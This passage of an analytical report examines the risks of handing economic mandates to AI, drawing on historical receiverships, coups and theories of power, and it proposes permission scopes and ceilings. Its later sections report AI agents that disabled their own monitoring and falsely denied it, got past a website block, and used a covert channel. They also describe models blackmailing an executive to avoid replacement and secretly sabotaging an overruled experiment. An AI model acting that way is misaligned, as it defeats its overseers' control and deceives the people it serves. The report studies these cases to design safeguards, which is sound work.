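In other cases too, the stronger party had armed superiority before it had the financial mandate. In early 1904, more than a year before Colton took over the customs, the US Navy shelled Dominican rebels and marines landed for five weeks. The United States overthrew Nicaragua's president before his successors asked for a receivership. Marines landed in Haiti before the treaty, and Britain had forced an earlier ruler of Egypt to give up Syria in 1840. So perhaps the mandates themselves had little effect, and the countries that lost their independence would have lost it anyway.

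Some occupations support this view because no financial mandate preceded them. The United States took over Cuba in 1906 and Haiti in 1915, and occupied the Mexican port of Veracruz in 1914. Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador had mandates but were not occupied. A financial mandate was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

Control of a country's finances could still have made an invasion more likely. In the Dominican Republic, the receivership gave the Americans some control over officials' salaries and a treaty they could accuse the government of breaking. In Egypt, foreign control provoked a revolt, and Britain invaded both to suppress it and because it threatened the bondholders' settlement. In Bengal, the Company's army won it the diwani, the right to collect taxes. Those taxes then helped to pay for a larger army, which went on to fight in other parts of India.

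Military superiority also can't explain why some mandates spread and others didn't. The United States was far stronger than Ecuador, but it let Roddy's authority lapse. It had troops in the Canal Zone, a strip of land running through Panama, and still gave up on controlling Panama's treasury. Its most important interest there was the canal, which it already controlled. In the Dominican Republic, it feared a German naval base and had no comparable control there.

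Eleven cases are too few to say how often a mandate like this spreads. In two of them, the Dominican Republic and Egypt, financial control led fairly clearly to foreign rule. Haiti doesn't count, because the marines arrived first, and Nicaragua is debatable. If the cases were independent draws from the same population, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 2% to 52%. But they weren't independent, because the same American officials moved from one receivership to another, and an Ottoman default helped cause Egypt's default.

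The countries in the sample are also unusual, because strong states rarely had to accept foreign control. Arroyo and Maurer note that Argentina and Brazil had defaulted but were never at risk of an American receivership. Both had modern navies, and Argentina was having two battleships built in Massachusetts in 1912. Exports could also protect a country. Maerean, Pedersen and Sharp (2022), in *‘Propitious contrast’*, show that Romania borrowed heavily without accepting foreign control, while Bulgaria, Greece and Serbia all had to accept it. They attribute Romania's cheap credit partly to its natural resources and desirable exports. In Emerson's terms, Romania depended less on any one lender. The eleven cases are therefore most informative about weak principals, and a country with a loyal army and good credit would probably do better than they did.

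### What separated the mandates that spread

The clearest difference is whether someone behind the delegate had both the means and a strong reason to take over. Colton in the Dominican Republic and Roddy in Ecuador had similar jobs, but the Dominican Republic mattered much more to Washington. An AI managing an economy would have no navy, but its developer's home government might. A small country that bought its economic management from a company in a powerful country would be in a position much like the Dominican Republic's. A rich country that built its own system would have less to fear from abroad and more from any of its own ministers who could give the system orders.

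How much of the government's income the delegate handled also mattered. The Dominican receiver collected the main source of revenue, paid the creditors and then passed on the government's share, so Washington could stop government salaries. The Ottoman creditors collected only particular taxes, and the government kept most of its revenue. A 1926 loan to Honduras used an even narrower method. Exporters had to buy special stamps from a New York bank to pay a 3% tax, and the United States agreed to turn away Honduran goods that lacked them. The lenders were repaid without any foreigner running a Honduran customs house or paying a Honduran official.

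A parliament could copy this by keeping the wages of soldiers, police, judges and its own staff out of an economic AI's control. The parliament could also hold six months of that pay in a separate account from which only people could release money. Such a reserve would have covered the Dominican government's unpaid salaries from June to November 1916, though it would not have stopped the marines.

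Delegates with several rival backers seem to have been safer for the country than those with one. This may be why creditors from many countries could collect Ottoman taxes for more than 30 years without any of them taking over the state. But the protection lasts only as long as the rivalry. Britain and France shared control of Egypt's finances for most of six years, until Britain invaded and France refused to join.

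The terms of the mandate probably mattered less than any of this, but some were worse than others. The Dominican government had promised not to borrow without American consent, which gave Washington a grievance when a civil war made borrowing hard to avoid. A parliament could let an AI advise against new debt or publish a warning about it without giving the AI or its developer the right to block it.

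These features tended to occur together, so we can't tell from these cases how much each one contributed. The Dominican Republic was close to the United States, militarily weak, strategically important and dependent on customs revenue. Ecuador was farther away and less important to Washington, and its government was willing to rewrite the constitution. It is hard to know whether the same constitution would have protected the Dominicans, since Porras had tried something similar in Panama and had given way under American pressure.

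## Whether economic, military and political power can be kept apart

The Dominican receivership began with customs, and within twelve years foreign officers were running the whole government. But in most modern countries, different people run the big companies, the army and the state. Anyone who wants to give an AI control of the economy but not of the police or parliament is relying on that separation to last.

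### Four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann argued in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986) that societies have no single centre of power. People get power over one another through four kinds of organisation, as Domhoff explains in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*:

- Ideological power belongs to organisations that offer meaning, moral rules and rituals, such as the medieval Catholic Church.
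- Economic power comes from extracting, making, distributing and consuming goods.
- Military power is organised physical violence.
- Political power is the regulation of a territory, which mainly means making rules and settling disputes.

Most theorists treat the army as part of the state. Hall and Schroeder, in *An Anatomy of Power*, call Mann's separation of the two the most distinctive part of his model. Mann separated them because the earliest states had few soldiers or none, most later states did not control every armed group in their territory, and some armies conquered land without any state directing them. Even a modern army that answers to a government has its own ranks and chain of command, which is why it can overthrow that government.

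The four kinds of power are distinct but entwined. Domhoff compares power to energy, because any form of it can turn into another: money can win political office, and a general can conquer a state. (Baldwin would add that the exchange rate depends on what you are trying to get.)

How easily one kind of power turns into another depends partly on technology. Around 1300, a European lord with armoured horsemen could defend his land and control his peasants without help from a king. Between 1302 and 1315, spearmen fighting on foot in close formation beat mounted nobles in a series of battles. The nobles now needed a standing army of infantry, which only a state could raise, and merchants lent states the money to pay for it. The lords lost their military independence even though nobody had changed the rules about which powers they could hold.

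### One elite or several

Even if the organisations are separate, the same people might run all of them. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that this had happened in the United States. The heads of the largest companies, the top military officers and the leading members of the executive branch had similar backgrounds and interests, and they moved into one another's jobs. Dwight Eisenhower had gone from general to president, and his first defence secretary, Charles Wilson, had run General Motors. Mills thought this group made the biggest decisions, such as whether to go to war, and left lesser ones to Congress and local governments.

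The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that similar backgrounds prove little. He argued that to show that an elite rules, researchers have to find decisions on which it disagreed with other people and check who won. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, by identifying who had successfully proposed or blocked policies on rebuilding the city centre, running the public schools, and choosing the parties' candidates. Different people were influential in each area, and the main exception was the mayor, Richard Lee. Dahl concluded that people who had a lot of one resource, such as money, often lacked others, such as popularity or public office.

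But Dahl studied only issues that had already come up for decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people can also use power to keep an issue off the agenda. Another political scientist, Nelson Polsby, objected that countless things fail to happen in every city, and that a researcher can't tell which of them a powerful person prevented.

Comparing similar places can help. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large employers, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on one company, U.S. Steel, didn't pass one until 1962. The company had done little to oppose a law and may not have needed to, because people in Gary expected it to object. The two cities may have differed in other ways too. Still, Dahl's method would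 have found little in Gary for most of those thirteen years, because there was no proposal for anyone to block.

A parliament that logged every proposal its freight AI made or blocked would miss the same thing. It could learn more by comparing towns that depend on the AI's trains with similar towns that don't, and looking for local reforms that only the second group has tried.

Mills and Dahl also studied different decisions. Different people can lead on a city's schools and its party nominations even if one small group decides whether the country goes to war. Power might therefore be divided in ordinary matters and still be concentrated in the most important ones.

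### Armies that could take over and mostly don't

Armies are the strongest counterexample to the claim that leverage always spreads. An army has more weapons than any other institution, has secret information that politicians need, and is the only army the government can turn to, yet generals don't run most countries. Factors other than resources, information and dependence must therefore affect whether military power becomes political power.

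A country wants an army strong enough to do anything civilians ask but obedient enough to do only what they authorise, as Blankshain (2020) explains in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called this the "civil-military problematique" in 1996. He added that an army can harm its country without seizing power, by using up its money or dragging it into unwanted wars.

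Armies sometimes take over governments. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a University of Illinois dataset, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Powell and Thyne's dataset covers illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the executive, and counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) reports more than 490 attempts since 1950. If the world had about 160 countries in an average year, that is roughly one attempt per country every 25 years.

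Countries differ widely from that average. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* (2022) described coups as mostly limited to the poorest countries, especially those with civil wars or severe security threats. Sweden and Canada have had none since 1945.

Just over half of the attempts in the Cline Center's data succeeded (472 of 880), but this doesn't mean that a typical army would have an even chance. Suppose success is worth B to the plotters, failure costs them C, and p is the probability of success. A coup is worth trying only if

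pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C).

If failure would be as bad for coup plotters as success would be good, their chance of success has to exceed 1/2 for an attempt to be worthwhile. If failure would be three times as bad, it has to exceed 3/4. Plotters whose chances are lower than this usually don't try, so most of them are missing from records of coup attempts. Anything that lowers the chance of success can therefore prevent coups without anyone noticing.

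An army that never attempts a coup can still influence decisions that belong to civilians. The historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, points out that American officers can frame the options, predict nasty consequences, leak information, appeal to friends in Congress, or carry out an order in a way that defeats its purpose. A freight AI could influence a ministry by several of the same means. Armies are good evidence that an institution with leverage need not take over, but much weaker evidence that its influence stays within its own domain.

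### Why soldiers obey

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professionalism keeps military power separate from political power. Under what he called "objective control", civilians give officers wide freedom to run military operations, and in return the officers stay out of politics. Huntington thought officers with their own expertise, entry standards and sense of duty would keep to this bargain. The arrangement closely resembles a bounded mandate for an AI.

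But the United States may not have relied on that bargain. Feaver later found that civilians habitually intruded in military matters during the Cold War and that the officer corps became more political, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. He put more weight on monitoring officers and punishing disobedience. But Risa Brooks, whose work Blankshain discusses, argues that close supervision cut short the exchange of views between civilians and officers as they planned for Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

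Several other things make a coup less likely to succeed, or less tempting to try.

Soldiers may refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the elite troops they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days.

Armed forces are also divided. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought for several hours against forces loyal to the country's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, but failed to remove him. The rebels included frontline troops from the south-west, where the army had taken some of its heaviest losses against jihadist insurgents, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Tchiani had himself seized power in 2023, after commanding the guard assigned to protect the president. Divisions can therefore give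 some soldiers a reason to rebel and others the means to stop them. Nor is the support of generals enough to prevent coups. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, examined 474 coups and found that junior and mid-ranking soldiers led a substantial share of them.

An army's pay usually comes from outside the army, and governments have used this to limit military power. The Mughal emperors kept Bengal's taxes out of its governor's hands, and the US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The central bank refused to give him money, many civil servants ignored his orders, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. But dividing control of an army also lets officers choose sides. In the United States, the president directs operations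 while Congress decides the army's size and equipment, and when the two disagree, officers tend to support whichever is closer to their own view.

Finally, officers learn that obeying elected civilians is part of their job. *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver's look back on 30 years of debate, stresses such norms, especially the principle that civilians have "the right to be wrong". These norms also affect what officers expect of each other. A colonel who despises the president may still not plot against him, because he assumes other colonels would report it.

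### Which restraints would survive with AI

Suppose a country replaced most of its soldiers with drones and vehicles under AI control. Refusal would then work differently. If a coup needed ten units, and each human commander would independently go along with it with probability 0.8, the chance that all ten would is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

If copies of one model controlled all ten units, they would probably all make the same choice, and the chance would be close to 0.8. Uniformity could also prevent a coup, because a model that reliably refused would refuse in every unit. But the country would then rely on the developer having trained that model correctly and on nobody changing it afterwards.

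If the government bought AI from several developers to keep its forces divided, the units might still be less independent than they looked. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Drones need electricity, spare parts and ammunition, though not wages. Controlling these supplies could restrain drones even more than controlling pay restrains soldiers, since an unpaid soldier may keep fighting for weeks but a drone's battery runs down within hours. The restraint fails if the AI that controls the drones, or someone working with it, also runs the power stations and the trains.

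A developer can train a norm into a model more consistently than a military academy can train it into cadets, and can test the model on thousands of imaginary orders. But the developer could also remove the norm from every copy with one update, whereas nobody could retrain an officer corps that quickly.

Replacing soldiers with AI would also entirely remove a restraint on how governments treat their people. Soldiers have parents, children and neighbours among the people they might have to shoot. A government that needs soldiers can't treat the population they come from too badly, or the soldiers may overthrow it or let others do so. The same reasoning applies to anything else a state needs people for.

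### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
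3. As AI takes over the work, the systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. For example, companies can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more workers.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and they may not be able to recover that ability.

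In Emerson's terms, the third step reduces the public's power over the state because the state depends less on the public. If a general strike would cost the state 10 units a week, the government would accept any settlement that cost it less than 10. If AI could do nine-tenths of the strikers' work, the government would accept only settlements that cost it less than 1, even though the strikers would have the same legal rights as before.

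Kulveit and colleagues offer two figures as evidence that economies depend on people: workers had received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. To show that states depend on people too, they cite Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that rulers built more inclusive institutions because they needed their subjects' labour, taxes and military service. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can be more independent of them. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if AI could do those jobs too.

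When people lose economic power, they can lose political influence too, even if the state supports them. People usually hope that one institution will correct another, for instance that the state will look after workers who lose their jobs. Suppose the government does this by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the government for income, and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the public has given up economic power and must rely entirely on political power, just when the state has less reason to listen.

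In a mild outcome, people could be richer than ever but make few of the decisions that shape the economy. In a severe one, they could struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt the first claim. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy after accounting for what wealthy people and organised groups wanted. Others replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on most of these questions. If institutions already serve the public poorly, the public has less influence to lose, but it is also less able to defend what it has.

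*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts and points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did a fifth of the work, they would keep some bargaining power. AI has kept improving so far, so it would be unwise to count on progress stopping.

The researcher Tom Davidson objects more directly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if nobody earns wages, he argues, people will still own the machines, land and shares, so the income will go to them. If AIs did earn wages, competition among AI workers that anyone can copy might push those wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax the rest.

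This reply applies only to people who own assets, and many people own little apart from their ability to work. Even shares are valuable only as long as courts enforce the owner's rights. Davidson accepts that wealth would become much more concentrated, but denies that everyone would lose their wealth.

On culture, Davidson thinks people with money will still decide what sells, even if AI makes most of what they watch and read. Davidson expects those who fall for harmful products to do visibly badly, and others to copy the people who are flourishing. This is plausible if people stay rich, so the cultural argument depends on the economic one.

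Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose power if their AIs were aligned. There are only a few dozen of them, and they would deal with each other often enough to reach a bargain. They could also ask honest AI advisers where their rivalry was leading. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

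The events of 1914 count against this. A few dozen people took Europe to war that summer, and by the end of 1918 the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian emperors had lost their thrones. But the people who chose war had no reliable forecast of what it would do to them, and Davidson expects future leaders to have one.

Davidson suggests leaving much of the problem until it appears, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. That time is useful only if the people who notice a problem can get it onto the political agenda. Gary, Indiana, took thirteen years longer than neighbouring East Chicago to act on air pollution, although everyone could smell it.

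Davidson also doubts whether losing control would be bad in itself, because a trustworthy AI might make better decisions than selfish or incompetent people. The argument seems to need AI to spend years neither seizing power nor properly looking after people's interests, and Davidson doubts whether that could last. Millions of AIs would be working on alignment in the meantime, and would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

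Davidson then tried to build the strongest case for the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. AIs that flatter their users and sometimes pursue their own aims sell better than truthful ones, and the people who profit from them adopt beliefs that justify doing so. People who insist on honest AI use less AI and fall behind.

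The disagreement is mostly about whether a small elite would keep control at the end. Ordinary voters lose their leverage in both versions, so the difference matters less than it might seem for a parliament trying to keep its reserved decisions.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson considers deliberate seizures of power more worrying. In April 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published the report *AI-Enabled Coups*, which starts from the fact that anyone seizing a country has always needed many people to cooperate. They describe three ways in which AI could remove that need:

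- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty. The army and the ministries might adopt the model without knowing, and it could pass the loyalty on to later models that it helped to build.
- A small group could keep for itself an AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

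Proposed safeguards against coups include training models to refuse to help with them, having auditors check models for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems. In effect, these measures would recreate some of the restraints on human armies. Refusal and shared access both make a coup less likely to succeed, so fewer people would think one worth trying.

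These scenarios are forecasts, and the coups in the historical datasets offer little evidence about them, because the plotters still needed people. A leader who replaced soldiers with AI would also take a great risk, since no human force would be left to stop the AI if it turned on the leader. A coup by people could therefore make a later takeover by AI easier.

A secret loyalty can enter the military through a civilian model. A developer could put one into a model that schedules trains, and the military might later sign a contract to use the same model to maintain its drones.

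### Many narrow grants to one model

Imagine that parliament rejects every proposal to give AI general power, but over ten years approves five narrow mandates, for freight, electricity, drug research, tax assessment and military drone maintenance. Each mandate goes to a legally separate system with its own budget and inspector, but all five systems are copies of one model, because that model was the best available each time. Every inspector truthfully reports that the system they oversee has stayed within its domain.

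Limits on each system don't limit what the systems can do together. This problem differs from mission creep because no mandate has widened.

Suppose the state would lose 10 units a week if freight stopped, but only 4 with human dispatchers as a fallback. The figures are the same for electricity, where engineers could run part of the grid by hand. Adding the two inspectors' estimates gives a weekly loss of 8 if both services stop. But the dispatchers need electricity for their signals and radios, and the engineers need trains to bring fuel. If neither fallback works without the other service, the state would lose 20 a week. The most it would concede to avoid losing both services is therefore more than double what the inspectors' estimates imply, even though both inspectors were right about their own domains.

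The copies could coordinate without sending each other messages. They had the same training, so they are likely to reach similar conclusions in similar situations, and each could predict the others by considering what it would do in their place. A flaw, a secret loyalty or a bad update from the developer could also affect all five at once, even if communication between the freight system and the grid were blocked.

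A researcher using Dahl's method would find five delegates, each influential in only one area, and might conclude that power was widely dispersed. Mills would have asked whether the delegates shared a background, such as the same schooling, that connected them.

Copies of a model can still behave differently. Each would have its own instructions and data, and perhaps further training for its job, so the tax system might report misconduct by the freight system. Parliament could test this by simulating misconduct by one copy and checking whether the others report it. It could also hold exercises in which freight and electricity fail on the same day, which would reveal the loss of 20 that separate exercises would miss.

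To limit the total authority any one model or developer holds, parliament could keep a public register of who holds each mandate. It could then forbid any model or developer to hold two services whose fallbacks depend on each other. This would sometimes force a ministry to accept the second-best system. A ministry concerned only with its own domain would have no reason to agree, so the rule would have to come from someone responsible for all the domains.

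## Confining an AI by its access and by its abilities

A public register can stop one model from accumulating five mandates, but each mandate also needs its own limits. Engineers can limit an AI's access, so that it can't open a customs database, or its abilities, so that it couldn't use the database even if it could open it. Governments can add limits that don't depend on the AI's design, such as collecting its surplus every year.

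### Passing on less than you hold

AI agents often split a job into parts and hand some to other agents, called sub-agents. OAuth, a common standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, wasn't designed for this. With OAuth, the user approves a fixed list of permissions in advance, but an agent works out its plan as it goes.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat each delegation as a contract. A delegation can cover only certain actions and resources, expire at a set time, require approval from several people, or limit how many times agents may pass it on. An agent can open a file only if someone who may open it has delegated that power to the agent, directly or through other agents, and the agent is working in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to. The agent loses access when the delegation expires or its session ends.

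An agent that passes on part of its job should also pass on only part of its power. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, recommend giving a sub-agent only the resources its own task needs. A small freight grant might look like this:

| Holder | Actions | Resources | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight AI | Read, schedule | North port, south port, coast railway | 31 December |
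| Vaccine agent | Read, schedule | Coast railway | Friday |
| Track checker | Read | Coast railway | In one hour |

If we write each scope as a set of pairs, such as (read, north port), the freight AI holds six pairs, the vaccine agent two and the track checker one. Each set lies inside the one above it:

S(checker) ⊆ S(vaccine) ⊆ S(freight).

If the vaccine agent tried to let the checker read customs records, the system would refuse, because the vaccine agent can't read them itself. The system would also refuse to extend the checker's access to Saturday. Each agent can pass on only the permissions it holds, so no sub-agent further down the chain could have a permission that the ministry never gave to the first agent.

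### A ceiling that good performance can't raise

An AI may change after it receives a grant, for instance by storing new memories or adding tools. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that the principal set a ceiling, C, at the start. If the AI requests the permissions Q, the system gives it at most

P = Q ∩ C,

which is the part of the request that lies under the ceiling. A freight AI that asked for the coast railway and the customs records would get only the railway. Good results could earn the AI more of the permissions under the ceiling, but only a new grant from the principal could raise the ceiling itself.

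Zhang and Zhang prove that the AI's effects then stay within the ceiling, because

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ C.

The proof has four conditions. A monitor must check every action that could have a protected effect, meaning one the principal wants to control. The monitor's description of an action must include every protected effect the action would have. Any power the AI passes on must also stay under the ceiling. The AI must be unable to tamper with the monitor.

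The principal also lists which changes to the AI leave the grant in force. A freight AI might keep its grant when it stores new delivery notes but lose it when the ministry installs a different developer's model. The system would then suspend the grant even without a request for extra authority. Otherwise, a model that parliament had never examined would receive the powers parliament gave its predecessor.

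The theorem doesn't cover whether an action serves the principal's intentions, or what the AI can learn by combining information it is allowed to see. It also covers only the effects the monitor tracks. For example, a monitor can confirm that the freight AI is allowed to delay a particular train, but it doesn't record what a town's mayor will do to get the train back. The AI's effective authority can therefore grow even though its actions pass every check.

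An AI can combine the answers to harmless requests to learn something it isn't allowed to ask for. Suppose it may ask for the total cargo of any group of nine or more shippers, but not for one shipper's cargo. If ten shippers sent 500 tonnes last week and nine of them sent 460, the tenth must have sent 40. Statisticians have long known about such attacks on databases. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found that limits on combined information were one of the main unsolved problems. A system could cap the number of requests or require a person to approve sensitive conclusions. But people use agents largely because they combine information well, so a strict cap would make them less useful.

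### When agents get around the limits

In October 2026, OpenAI published two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A user had told one agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. During a later repair, the agent took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program to a new system and removed the connection to the monitor so that the program would match an example, then falsely told the user it hadn't.

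These agents broke Zhang and Zhang's condition that an AI must be unable to tamper with its monitor. They had access to the monitor because it was part of the software they were working on. Engineers could make tampering much harder by running the monitor on a separate system that the agents can't edit.

OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation". Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) noted that the cases arose in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't rate them among its most severe. The newsletter thezvi, commenting on another of OpenAI's disclosures, praised the company's openness but called getting around restrictions to finish a task "the most classic alignment failure of all". The right remedy depends on the explanation. Clearer instructions might help an agent that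 misread an order about chat messages, but they wouldn't help if the agent was acting to avoid being watched. The false denial is also hard to explain as a misreading.

Other agents acted on systems where OpenAI's controls didn't stop them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The site blocked its first request, but the model got around the restriction, even though its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. An AI grader then marked some of the model's answers as correct, so training may have rewarded what it did. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it, reasoning that the owner had "effectively abandoned" the money.

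Those cases date from June. That month, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This may be the hospital-bed case, since OpenAI's account didn't name the website. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

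OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. A freight AI couldn't work under that rule, because it has to exchange messages with ports, hauliers and customs staff all day.

Giving sub-agents separate scopes also doesn't keep them apart if they can all write to the same place. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents used an internal software store as a message board, where they compared progress and asked each other for help. This was a covert channel in Lampson's sense, because nobody had meant the store to carry messages.

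Tighter scopes would still prevent some trouble. Australia's cyber security agency discussed an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. If it had been able to change only its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place.

We can't tell from these cases how often agents misbehave. OpenAI had listed 19 by mid-October, but we don't know how many tasks its agents had performed. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required it to disclose such incidents, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that excludes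 tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, has the same weakness because it relies mostly on public reports. It may omit much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. A parliament could reduce this uncertainty by making incident reports a condition of the freight mandate.

### Leverage from permitted access

An agent can also gain leverage without bypassing any limits. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email and could send messages without approval. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair.

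Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. They did so in up to 96% of trials, a figure Australia's assistant technology minister later cited, according to AInauten's *AI models already ‘doing things their creators never intended’*. The models almost never made threats when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's.

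The model was permitted to read and send email, so restricting it to permitted actions would not have stopped the threat. J. Edgar Hoover's influence likewise came partly from information his agents had collected in the course of their work.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, since the emails showed the model the affair and the deadline and left it few other ways to prevent the replacement. The researchers acknowledged this and said they knew of no such case in real use. In a version that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) criticised research on AI scheming more broadly for relying on anecdotes and often lacking proper control conditions.

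The 96% rate comes from one carefully built situation, so it can't be used to predict how a freight AI would behave. It does show that models could recognise private information as leverage and use it. A freight AI would see far more private information than the simulated models did, and over many years.

Developers can train models out of particular behaviours. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they also found other failures. In one new scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment and the project leader overrules the objection. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an unauthorised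 action in one run. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, though many of them openly blocked or changed the work without permission.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing only some of the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output also included a statement that it might be in a test.

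Open interference is less dangerous than hidden interference because the project leader can reverse it, but in both cases the AI has taken over someone else's decision. It may have good reasons. In one run of another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a company founder who was misleading investors, and it warned them although the founder had told it to stop acting. Many people would approve of that warning, but a freight AI that could override a corrupt minister could also override an honest one it had misjudged. Parliament would be safer with an AI that openly refused orders it considered corrupt and reported them to an inspector, since people would then decide what to do about the minister.

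### Bounded AI

Developers could build an AI that is capable in only some respects, instead of limiting what a more broadly capable one can reach. A 2025 proposal called bounded AI describes systems that are powerful in one domain, too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe, and easy for people to interrupt. Its supporters offered it as a fallback in case nobody slows AI development or learns to align arbitrarily powerful systems in time.

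The proposal depends on the conjecture that some combinations of abilities would provide the main benefits of superintelligence without the main dangers. For example, an AI could be scored from 0 to 10 on chemistry and on persuasion. If discovering important drugs took a chemistry score of 8, and causing a catastrophe took 8 in chemistry and 6 in persuasion, then an AI with 8 in chemistry and 3 in persuasion would be both useful and safe. But nobody could build such an AI if any training that raised chemistry to 8 also raised persuasion to at least 6.

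Supporters cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what they want. It has removed a bottleneck in biology, and it won't cause a catastrophe by itself. They argue that other drug-research systems could also do without knowledge of politics or society, which would make them bad at manipulating people.

Confining an AI's abilities to a domain doesn't make it safe within that domain. Drug-design software with no skill in politics still generated 40,000 toxic molecules. Supporters of bounded AI therefore want limits on a system's effects both inside and outside its domain, with stricter limits outside, where people have less control. They also exclude domains that are dangerous and poorly understood, such as AI safety research as a whole.

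Several related proposals restrict how an AI acts more than what it knows:

- **Tool AI.** Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that AI could recommend actions and leave people to carry them out, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be more useful, so users would prefer them. A tool can also have real authority without any permission to act, if dispatchers adopt every timetable it suggests.
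- **AI services.** In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, described many separate systems that each do a limited task. For freight, one could forecast cargo, another could draw up timetables and a third could check them. None of them would need a long-term goal for the whole network. But if all three were copies of one model, they could share a flaw or a secret loyalty.
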